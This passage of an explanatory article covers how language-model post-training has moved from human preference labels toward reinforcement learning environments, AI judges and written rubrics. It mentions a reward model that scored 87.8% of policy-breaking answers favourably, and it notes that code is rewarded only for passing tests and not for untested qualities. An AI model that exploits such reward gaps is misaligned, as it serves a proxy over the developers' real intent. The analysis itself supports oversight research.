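The last ratio is an estimate, because Thinking Machines, Inkling's developer, didn't say how many GPUs it used for pretraining. GPU-hours also exaggerate the change, since chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate answers than when they train on them. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning run, 4,096 of 4,864 chips only generated answers. Still, the trend is clear. Lambert also cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

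Much of this goes into environments in which a model practises tasks with tools. Lambert estimates that there are about a million environments. Beam, which Reflection built for coding and agent work, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts.

### What remains for human preference data

Compute is a poor measure of influence, though. Running the tests for a long coding task may use thousands of times as much compute as judging tone, but users will notice both. Microsoft trained separate specialist models for science and maths, for agentic coding, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them by training one model on their answers. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but 2% of the tokens, because those answers were much shorter. The company balanced the mixture by examples and found that the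 small share of tokens did no harm.

That training still uses human preferences. Microsoft AI trained its reward model only on comparisons by human annotators, hired through several vendors. To check the reward model, it also had annotators rate answers from training runs. People then compared the finished model with other models on 1,276 tasks.

Microsoft limits when the preference score counts. In one audit, the reward model gave at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 to 87.8% of the answers that broke the company's safety policy. Microsoft therefore gives any answer that breaks the policy the lowest possible reward, regardless of its preference score. For prompts with precise instructions, the preference score counts only if all the sampled answers do equally well on the checks for those instructions. The company also uses AI judges because it can change their instructions without waiting for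 new human data.

Other developers say less. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4, for example, uses a generative judge with rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify. The survey notes that developers often document such criteria only in part. Readers can rarely work out from reports like these how much of a model's reward came from people.

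### Has the tie to people weakened or moved?

Developers may be weakening the tie between models and human preferences. Most of the compute now goes into training that often involves no human opinion of the answer, and even the "preference" labels may come from another model. That model probably learned from human feedback, but each step away from that feedback can lose information and add new biases. Models also write many of the criteria for judging answers. For the Skill-RM judge, Chen and colleagues used a language model to help collect criteria and procedures from research papers and benchmark documents.

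The other reading is that human preferences now anchor models through the tests, rubrics and principles people write, rather than through labels. People decided that R1 should reason in one language even if that made it slightly less accurate, and that an unsafe answer should never earn credit for being well written. These decisions affect every answer in training, whereas a single comparison affects the reward only slightly. People can also bring more time and expertise to them than an annotator has for one pair of answers.

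The second reading fits chat and safety training well. The constitution experiments suggest that changing the written standards can change a model's behaviour a lot, whereas such changes would have little effect if the standards had replaced labels in name only. The first reading is stronger for long tasks in which a program checks only the outcome. People want code to be readable and safe as well as to pass its tests, but the policy gets no reward for qualities that nobody turned into a test.

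When a written guide replaces human comparisons, the model's training reflects different people's preferences. InstructGPT's reward depended on the choices of OpenAI's contractors. Microsoft's style guide, which asks for few emojis and warmth without sycophancy, describes what the company considers a good answer. Users can argue with a published guide more easily than with a reward model's weights, but they have no say in what it contains unless the developer asks them.
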